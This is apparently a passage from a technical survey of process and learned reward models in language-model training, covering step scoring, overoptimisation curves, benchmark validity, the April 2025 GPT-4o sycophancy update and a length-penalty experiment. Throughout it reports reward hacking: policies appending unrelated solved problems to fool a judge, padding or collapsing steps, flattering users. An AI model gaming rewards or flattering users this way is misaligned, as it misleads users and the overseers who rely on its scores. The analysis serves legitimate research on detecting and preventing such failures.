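Multiplying the step scores penalises long solutions even when every step is probably correct. Taking the minimum removes the penalty for length, but one bad step sharply lowers the score. A fatal error in a long solution barely changes the average, and the sum can rank that solution far above a short, sound one. These differences matter little when a reward model only picks among existing solutions of similar length, but they matter more in training, where the policy can change how many steps it writes.

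### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues tested a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, separately, how often a solution with a correct final answer contained a wrong step. Annotators judged the steps for 200 problems per model. In each case the system wrote 96 solutions and chose one, either by majority vote on the final answer or by a vote weighted by a reward model's scores.

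| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
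| Imitation, then reinforcement on outcome model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement on process model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two systems were almost equally good at final answers, but the one that had learned only from final answers made many more hidden errors. However, the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 31.7% if it counted when either did. The differences among the last few rows are too small to mean anything.

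More surprisingly, the outcome reward model did nearly as well as the process reward model at avoiding hidden errors. Its predictions agreed more closely with the step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on, probably because it is easier to learn what a sound step looks like than to work out when two errors will cancel. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to their dataset. The two reward models are also hard to compare fairly, because the process model started from the outcome model's parameters and then learned from a small number of step labels.

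*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used MATH, a harder collection of competition problems, and far more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. To make each label more informative, the researchers mostly showed annotators solutions that the current process reward model scored highly but that reached a wrong final answer.

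They then drew up to 1,860 solutions per test problem and used each method to choose one. The process reward model chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4%, and majority voting for 69.6%. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions. A larger set of candidates contains more lucky or persuasive failures, so careful checking should help most when there are many candidates.

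In the large-scale comparison, however, the two reward models learned from different data. The outcome model's set was about ten times larger, with 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, but it lacked the convincing wrong solutions deliberately selected for the process model. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the two models are therefore not directly comparable. They also did not train the model that wrote the solutions with reinforcement learning, so their result shows how well step scores help choose among solutions, not what happens when a policy learns from those scores. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, adds that nobody knew how far the results would generalise beyond mathematics.

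### Process reward models in 2026

Ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers has since brought a model to 92% on GSM8K, above the best result of 87% that Uesato and colleagues got with a model ten times the size. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes rewards from a program that checks the final answer as a core driver of progress in reasoning models. Such a program, called a *verifier*, needs no training and is hard to trick into accepting a wrong answer, but it ignores the steps that led to the answer.

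Researchers use process reward models to choose among finished solutions, to guide a search through unfinished ones, and to reward policies. Many of these models now write an explanation before they judge a step. *PRO-Step* (September 2026) describes the research as still concentrated on formal reasoning, where a step is either valid or not. It extends step grading to questions that require searching for documents, where a step must be both logical and supported by the passages found. *BioPRM* (2026) extends step grading to laboratory protocols in biology.

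Process reward models that detect errors better have not reliably chosen better solutions. On ProcessBench, the Math-Shepherd reward model has an F1 score of 31.5 and one trained on PRM800K has 56.5. Yet when Gadetsky and colleagues used each model to choose among eight solutions, both averaged 60.4% right answers over three tests. All ten process reward models in that comparison, including the unsupervised one, scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. At least one of the eight solutions was right for 69.1% of problems, so every model missed many available right answers.

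The scores are also less trustworthy on hard problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that the product of the step scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH, but many correct solutions to a harder set of problems got low scores. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a process reward model is a learned judge, so using one to grade steps brings back the gameability that verifiers had removed. It proposes using a program to check each step against declared types for the operation's inputs and outputs. This works where a program can express what a step should do, but a step can have the right type and still be false.

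### What policies do with step scores

Rahman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model using a reward model that explains and judges every step, then gives a verdict $y$ on the whole solution, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The maths model writes 16 solutions to each problem. A solution's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward of the 16, all divided by the standard deviation of their rewards. Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely.

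At first, the reward depended only on the reward model's verdict, with no rules for the format. Within 50 to 100 training steps the reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on the tests fell to almost zero. In one case the policy was asked how long a walk takes at a certain speed. The correct answer was 204 minutes, but the policy answered 2.5, then added an unrelated exercise in multiplying a matrix by −½ and solved that correctly. The reward model judged this exercise instead of the original problem and gave full marks.

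Next they added credit for the steps. If the reward model marks $k$ of $n$ steps as correct, the solution earns

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y.$$

Suppose a solution has 5 steps, one of them wrong, and the verdict is 0. Its reward is 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. Splitting the 4 correct steps into 19 smaller ones raises the reward to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38, even though the solution is just as wrong as before.

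An extra 0.06 can have a large effect on training, even though a right verdict earns 0.6, because the advantage depends on the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose all 16 solutions to a hard problem are wrong, eight in the short form and eight in the long one. The average reward is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so the short solutions get an advantage of −1 and the long ones +1. If only the verdict were rewarded, all 16 would earn the same reward and the policy would learn nothing from them. So on problems where the policy has made no progress, the credit for steps strongly trains it to write more steps.

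The policy learned to divide its solutions into more steps. Rahman and colleagues compare two solutions to a problem that asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The solution written after 80 training steps had 19 steps. The one written after 270 had 39, with separate steps to note that 17 is a number in base $b$, that 97 is another, and that both need converting. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70, but the longer one wrongly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16, then drops it two steps later. A false step like this lowers the score by at most 0.4/39, or about 0.01 points, in a solution of 39 steps, and by at most about twice that in a solution of 19.

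Another formula had the opposite effect. It gives each correct step $+1/K$ and each incorrect one $-1/K$, where $K$ is the number of steps in the solution. A perfect solution therefore always totals 1, but the method then compares each step's reward with the average over all steps in the group, which favours correct solutions with fewer steps. If a group contains two perfect solutions, one written as a single step and the other as ten, their steps earn 1 and 0.1 respectively, and the average over the eleven steps is 0.18. The single step is 0.82 above that average. Each of the ten is 0.08 below it, and because a step's advantage also includes those of the steps after it, the first of the ten has an advantage of $-0.82$. Training therefore favours the single-step solution, and the policies did collapse their work into one step.

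Policies can also exploit rewards based on the minimum step score. Gadetsky and colleagues used a method based on an approximate minimum, which gives no credit for extra sound steps. In fewer than 50 rounds, one policy still learned to exploit a reward model trained on human step labels. The same policy showed no signs of exploiting their unsupervised reward model through the end of training, but a different policy eventually exploited both reward models. They could not fully explain why the unsupervised model was more resistant to exploitation.

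### Keeping the policy honest about steps

To deal with the appended problems, Rahman and colleagues gave no reward to a solution unless it contained exactly one marked answer with nothing after it. To deal with the step counts, they either added step-related penalties or rewarded only the verdict, with no explicit credit for steps. The reward model still examines every step before it reaches that verdict, so the step judgements can influence the reward without giving the policy a fraction to manipulate.

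They also tried a method they call *selective advantage*. Each solution gets its advantage $A$ from the verdict, and step $j$ keeps it only if the judgement of the step agrees:

$$A_j = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } A \ge 0 \text{ and step } j \text{ is correct, or } A < 0 \text{ and step } j \text{ is incorrect},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the ticket solution were accepted as correct, training would reinforce step 1 and not affect the others. Without a penalty on steps, this method also led to very long solutions, because the reward model failed to keep track of them and marked few of their steps as incorrect.

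On three competition-level tests, training with selective advantage averaged 44.0%, training with rewards for the verdict alone 41.1%, and training with a verifier that checked final answers 38%. Over six tests, the policy trained on verdicts scored 47.4% and the one trained with the verifier 43.9%. Some of these tests are tiny, and on one of them the difference is a single problem, but the gap was about the same when the researchers averaged 16 attempts at every problem (45.2% against 41.4%). The result is striking because the reward model's labels were made without right answers. It also depends on rules that Rahman and colleagues added after seeing how each version failed, and a longer run or a stronger policy might find an exploit the rules don't cover.

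VeriGate uses step scores more cautiously, only when the verifier provides no training signal. If some sampled solutions to a problem are right and others wrong, training uses the verifier alone. If all are right, the problem produces no update. If all are wrong, which is common on hard problems, training uses the process reward model instead. For the smaller of two policies that Agrawal and colleagues trained, all sampled solutions were wrong on 46% of MATH problems before training, and still on 40% after one pass through the data.

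When the step scores are in use, each step gets credit for itself and for everything after it:

$$c_j = \sum_{k \ge j} r_k, \qquad A_j = \frac{c_j - \bar c}{\sigma(c)},$$

where $r_k$ is the score of step $k$, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the average and standard deviation of $c$ over all steps of all solutions to the problem. A step that looks good but leads nowhere therefore earns less than one that makes good later steps possible. The table gives accuracy averaged over six tests for the smaller policy, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

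| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 24.8% |
| Verifier only, with an improved training formula | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, no verifier | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, gated by verifier | 26.7% |
| Cumulated step scores, no verifier | 21.7% |
| Cumulated step scores, gated by verifier (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

The gate matters more than the formula. Training on the product of step scores more than halved accuracy without the gate but improved it slightly with the gate. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, VeriGate raised average accuracy from 42.0% to 43.6%. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12% for the two model sizes, but these are averages of relative gains, where solving one more problem on a 30-problem test can count as a 50% improvement.

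They also prove that the advantages don't change if a policy finds a trick that raises or rescales all values of $c$ for a problem by the same amount. But splitting a solution into more steps raises some values more than others. Take two wrong solutions whose steps all score 0.9, one with 4 steps and one with 8. The first step has $c = 3.6$ in the short solution and $c = 7.2$ in the long one, against an average of 3.45, so the long solution gets a much larger push for being long. The formula therefore seems open to step inflation on the problems where it applies, though a single right solution in the group protects the policy by switching the formula off.

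The gate reduced the policy's reliance on the quirks of one reward model. On hard problems, the policy trained on the product of scores scored 0.51 under the reward model used in its training but only 0.03 under an independent one, while VeriGate's policy scored 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies still solved fewer than 2% of those problems, so the better-scoring steps had not yet led to many correct answers.

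### When the steps are part of the goal

Whether the steps are the right thing to reward depends on what the user wants. A pupil who asks how to price the tickets needs the explanation, and a wrong step in it does harm even if the total is right. Uesato and colleagues make this point about education, and for that reason they counted hidden errors separately. Checking the final answer filters out solutions that get it wrong, but not those that reach the right answer by a faulty argument. The steps of a proof are the whole product, and somebody will carry out the steps of a laboratory protocol one by one. If an AI agent deceives someone on the way to a good result, most people would not call the result good. In all these cases, valid or acceptable steps are constituents of a good result.

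For a traveller who asks only for an arrival time, sound steps matter only as a means to the right answer. They correlate with it, much as length correlates with quality, but a policy can produce any number of true statements without getting closer to the answer, as the 39-step solution showed. A gate that puts the verifier first is sensible for such users.

The same gate is a poor fit when the steps are constituents. If the ticket solution appears in a group with several wrong ones, VeriGate gives a positive advantage to all four of its steps, including the £9 ticket, without using the process reward model. Selective advantage would at least withhold credit from the faulty steps. A designer who wants valid reasoning for its own sake could instead require both a right answer and no steps marked incorrect, though an unreliable judge of steps will then reject some good solutions.

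The number of steps in a solution isn't part of the goal, even when the steps themselves are. *VersaPRM* (2025) reflects this in its labels. A *good* step is correct, easy to verify, fits what came before and shows some insight, while an *OK* step is correct but redundant, or makes only slight progress. If only good steps counted towards $k$ in the formula with $k/n$, adding 15 redundant steps to a solution with 4 good steps and 1 bad one would cut its credit for steps from 0.32 to 0.08 instead of raising it. The judge would then have the difficult task of deciding whether a small step is a helpful detail or filler, and the answer is different for a beginner than for an expert.

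Graders also have to judge whether a step is valid, not just whether it looks convincing, because rewarding how reasoning looks can make it less informative about how the model reached its answer.

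## Testing a reward on the policy it has trained

The maths policies learned to split their solutions into dozens of steps only once they were training on step scores. Tests on stored solutions would probably have missed the problem, because solutions split this way were presumably rare until training rewarded them. Every learned reward has this difficulty. Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of answers, the *audit distribution*, and report how often the model picks the better answer. During training, the model has to judge the answers that the policy produces after optimisation against this same reward, the *policy-induced distribution*.

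### How training magnifies a small error

Suppose a policy invents a source in 1% of its answers. The reward model adds 3 points for an invented source, because answers that cited sources were usually better in the preference data. About 2% of random pairs of this policy's answers contain exactly one answer with an invented source. Even if the reward model misranks all of these pairs, its accuracy drops by only 2 percentage points.

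Then the policy trains on this reward. Under the exact solution of the drift-penalised objective, a lead of 3 points multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{3/\beta}$, which is about 400 when $\beta = 0.5$. If the answers score alike in other respects, the share with an invented source rises from 1% to 80%. Of random pairs of the trained policy's answers, 32% contain exactly one with an invented source. The reward model has not changed, but the same fault now lowers its accuracy by 32 points instead of 2.

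In this example, the fault already occurred in the original policy's answers, so a large enough audit could have found it. But training can also produce answers unlike any in the audit. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, name wrong extrapolation beyond the training data as a primary source of *overoptimisation*, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. They trace it to noisy, inconsistent labels and to neural networks' tendency to learn shortcuts. Lamparth and colleagues proved that tests on stored answers cannot certify a correction to a reward model.

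Testing the trained policy also requires a way to evaluate it other than the learned reward. The robots' faulty rewards scored the worse policies higher, so a test that used only those rewards would have passed those policies.

### A gold reward in place of people

Tracking the true reward throughout training with human judges would take a very large number of judgements, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used one large reward model as the second judge instead. This *gold* reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The researchers used its labels to train smaller *proxy* reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters and learned from up to 90,000 comparisons. They then optimised a policy's answers against one proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and plotted how the gold and proxy scores changed as the policy drifted from its starting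 point.

They set the starting policy's average score to zero and measured gold scores in standard deviations. In place of the Kullback-Leibler drift $D$ they used its square root, $d = \sqrt{D}$, because $D$ grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. The gold scores then followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

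In both curves, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and between proxies, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

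For best-of-N, the drift is $D = \log N - (N-1)/N$, which depends only on $N$, so it doesn't need measuring. The table applies this formula to a made-up proxy with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| N | Drift $D$ | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 4.99 | 2.23 | 0.99 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold reward peaks at 1.00 near N = 150 and then falls, so drawing 60,000 answers is hardly better than drawing 4. A designer who sees only the proxy score would not notice the decline, because the proxy score keeps rising.

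Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve when they had data only up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is less certain because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it probably doesn't hold for very small amounts of training.

### What makes the gold reward fall

Selection on noise can't explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra proxy point would bring a fixed fraction of a gold point, or one half if there were equal amounts of signal and noise. The gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall.

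Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline, and so most of $\beta$, to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on and the proxy's scores are less reliable on them. This is an interpretation of the curves, since they did not examine which features the policies exploited, but it fits their finding that larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$.

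More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Using four times as many labels improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same labels four times made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same drift.

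One of their results supports ordinary audits, though they call the evidence weak. Proxies with the same validation loss seemed to hold up about equally well under optimisation, whether that loss came from their size or their number of labels. But all these proxies belonged to one family of models and learned from one judge, so they may have shared the same faults. Two proxies with different faults could behave differently at the same loss.

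The gold reward has a similar limitation. Like the proxies, it is a language model trained to predict preferences, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' scores may be substantially correlated with one another. If the proxy and the gold model share some mistakes, a policy can exploit them without lowering the gold reward, and human judges would then record a larger fall than the gold model does.

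Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found it in policies trained directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a length correction changed the win rate at a given drift, but did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

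### How far more labels go

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, based on a simple model of selection. They treat the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers, and the labels carry no information about any others. The best of $m$ draws lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, which limits what the labels can achieve. The permitted drift $D$ sets a separate limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. Together,

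$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{D,\; \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $D$ exceeds the logarithm, more drift can't raise the limit. Doubling the number of labels therefore justifies only about 0.7 more drift.

To test this, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, a fixed policy wrote 8,192 answers. They then found the N at which each proxy's choices had the highest average gold reward. This peak rose linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation between proxies trained on clean labels, and 95% to 96% when about a third of the labels contradicted the gold ranking. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\log M$ fitted about as well.

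Returns diminish steeply on either curve. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises from 2.53 to 3.55. Another rise of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

The formula describes what a developer could achieve by stopping optimisation at exactly the right point. Aouad and colleagues found that point by looking at the gold reward, which real developers don't have. In their proof, the proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the labels, so stronger optimisation against it may stop helping but does no harm on average. An ordinary reward model doesn't discount its scores for uncertainty in this way, so optimising against it can also make the policy worse. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and they name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

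### What a benchmark score predicts

Most developers choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how useful such a score is. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from previously unpublished real conversations. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time on these.

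One part of the benchmark, unlike the rest, uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. If the spread were larger, training would push the policy towards the highest-scoring colour more strongly than towards answering correctly.

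Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models for best-of-N. One policy, an early version of Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to each question in seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each reward model picked one answer per question. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the accuracy of its picks was 0.87, so the benchmark predicted best-of-N accuracy well.

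They then trained the same policy by reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 points on nine tests. A version trained by direct preference optimisation, on the same preference data used for the reward models, averaged 60.3. Reward models that scored very low on the benchmark produced worse policies. But once a suitable reward model scored about 50, a higher score hardly mattered. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that performed about as well as the version trained by direct preference optimisation.

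The reward model's fit with the policy and its training prompts mattered more than its benchmark score. When the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy, the trained policy did much worse, even if the reward model was among the best on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found this problem even with reward models built from Llama Instruct, though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy share a base model and differ only in their later training. Results dropped too when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than the policy. Other benchmarks also failed to predict the results of reinforcement learning, and weakening the drift penalty did not close the gap.

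Drift plausibly explains the contrast with best-of-N. Picking from 16 answers produces a drift of only 1.8, whereas training can make the policy's answers so different from the stored ones that a reward model's score on the stored ones is a poor guide. Drift doesn't explain why a shared lineage helps, and Malik and colleagues establish the pattern without testing a mechanism. They cite an earlier finding by Razin and colleagues that training also depends on how much a reward model's scores vary among the policy's own answers. If the reward model ranks those answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, the policy has little to learn from.

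Malik and colleagues tested seventeen reward models with one starting policy, which is a narrow basis for a general rule. For each reward model, they report the best checkpoint from runs with various settings. A policy that improved and then declined would look as good as one that stayed at its peak, so their figures can't show how prone each reward model is to overoptimisation. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

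### Labelling the current policy's answers

When training moves the policy away from the labelled data, developers can train it a little at a time, collecting new labels on its current answers and retraining the reward model after each round. In the example of the invented sources, about 20 of 1,000 random pairs from the original policy would expose the fault, compared with about 320 of 1,000 from the trained policy. With more of these pairs, the next round of labels can correct the fault, as long as the labellers recognise an invented source.

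Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict how much this would help. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, and each round follows the curve from its beginning, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta\, d \log k.$$

The last term is the gain from retraining. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $d = 5$, four rounds would add 1.4 standard deviations of gold reward, and sixteen rounds would add 2.8. If every round needs the same number of labels, doubling the gain would take four times as many labels. The part of the loss caused by selecting on noise does not change with the number of rounds.

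This prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption. The formula also can't hold for large $k$, since it would predict unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds.

Evidence from retraining is mixed at best. Tien and colleagues relabelled their robots' behaviour 50 times and still got poor policies. The mismatched-prompt results in *RewardBench 2* suggest that training data close to the policy's own is useful, but those reward models learned from fixed datasets, so nobody retrained them as the policy changed.

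Collecting human labels on the current policy's answers has several drawbacks. Human labels are expensive enough that Gao and colleagues designed their whole experiment to avoid them. These labels also lose some of their value as soon as the policy changes, and training has to wait for each new batch. The finished reward model may work well only with the policy it was trained alongside, as McKinney and colleagues found.

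New labels also correct only the faults that labellers object to. If labellers like a correlate for its own sake, their labels will keep favouring it in every round.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users provide labels of this kind all the time by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down under its answers. In April 2025, OpenAI gave these clicks a larger role in training GPT-4o, which about 500 million people a week were using through ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

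The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tended to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published a first account of what had happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days of the release, and a more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

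According to the second account, OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes, including to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually.

The combined model then went through the usual checks. Offline tests, which measure skills such as mathematics, coding and chat on fixed sets of tasks, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's deployment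 checks included no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

A few experts were uneasy about the model, but the numbers were favourable, and OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, two days of monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

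These events are well established, at least by OpenAI's own account, but its explanation of the cause is less certain. OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model became disingenuous as a result. Its second account was more careful. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to make the model sycophantic, and it believed they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

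The natural test of this explanation would be to retrain the model without the thumbs signal, then without each of the other changes, and compare the results. Neither account reports such an experiment. The explanation is still plausible, because users click thumbs-up on answers that flatter them as well as on answers that help them. Their approval is therefore partly a response to flattery, which is only a correlate of help, and a policy can produce flattery more easily than help.

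The failure also shows a limit of testing on the policy's own answers. OpenAI collected reactions to the new model's answers, including from real users, but the A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which overlap with the signal the update had added to training. If users reward flattery with clicks, a model trained on clicks will do well in a test that counts them. Gao and colleagues could see their gold reward fall only because they did not train the policy on it.

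OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality problems, as possible grounds for stopping a release. It committed to doing this based on indirect measurements or expert impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models before release, and weight long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback.

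A dedicated test should make the same failure less likely to recur. For faults nobody has yet identified, the commitment to act on expert impressions matters more, since those impressions were the only warning OpenAI had before the release. Neither account specifies how serious experts' concerns must be to stop a launch when the quantitative results are favorable.

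## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes. Lamparth and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment that varied only the reward's length penalty, to see what else changes in a policy when it no longer has an incentive to write long answers.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters, on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent reward model with 8 billion parameters, minus $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 and 8 and repeated each setting with four random seeds, for twelve runs of 600 steps each.

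They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options. On TriviaQA, the policies also had to state the probability that each answer was right. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the TriviaQA answers against the reference answers.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
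|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

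The policy trained with the strongest penalty got far more trivia questions wrong, while its stated confidence rose slightly. The penalty did shorten the answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the problem. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell. Higher stated confidence accounted for only 0.04 of the increase. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. At $\lambda = 8$, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, which is wide for a test with 1,000 questions and suggests that the four runs differed a good deal. At $\lambda = 4$, the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the edge of statistical significance.

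### Why the policy may have become overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty shifted optimisation from length to confidence. Language models often write more when they are unsure, because they add qualifications and alternatives. Earlier experiments found that reward models score the same answer higher when its stated confidence is higher, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models can rank a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. A length penalty further increases the incentive to drop hedges.

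This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. It predicts that among equally long answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores the more confident ones higher, and that this affects the trained policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues propose a regression to test this but did not run it.

The explanation also accounts for the change in confidence better than the change in accuracy. Dropping hedges should make a wrong answer sound surer, but it doesn't obviously turn a right answer into a wrong one. The policy might have refused more questions or failed to give a usable answer. Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals. They consider an increase unlikely, partly because the grader used reference answers, but such a grader would still mark a refusal as wrong. This is worth checking because an earlier experiment they cite, by Miao and colleagues, trained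 three language models with a penalty of the same form and found that the policies still got worse late in training, becoming too cautious and refusing too much.

Sycophancy did not change detectably. In a separate test, a simulated user challenged the policy's answers. The policy abandoned 58% of its correct answers without a length penalty, 65% at $\lambda = 4$ and 60% at $\lambda = 8$, compared with 65% before training.

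### How removing one preference can strengthen another

Suppose, for illustration, that length and confidence each have a standard deviation of 1 in the reference policy's answers, and that their correlation is −0.6 because hedged answers are longer. Suppose also that the learned reward adds 1 point for each standard deviation of length and 0.5 for each standard deviation of confidence, although both are only correlates of what matters.

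Assume also that the two features follow a normal distribution and that the drift penalty is $\beta = 1$. The exact solution multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. For a normal distribution and a reward that is a weighted sum of features, this leaves the spread unchanged and moves the averages by the covariance matrix times the weights, divided by $\beta$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.6\\ -0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7\\ -0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

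Average length rises by 0.7 and average confidence falls by 0.1, even though the reward puts a weight of 0.5 on confidence. That weight alone would raise confidence by 0.5, but the weight on length favours long answers, which tend to be hedged, and this lowers confidence by 0.6.

Now remove the weight on length:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.6\\ -0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.3\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

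Answers become shorter than they were before training, and confidence rises by 0.5. The reward's weight on confidence is the same in both cases. The preference for length had been limiting confidence, and the correction removed that limit. A test of the reward model would show no weight on length and an unchanged weight on confidence, so the correction would appear to have worked perfectly.

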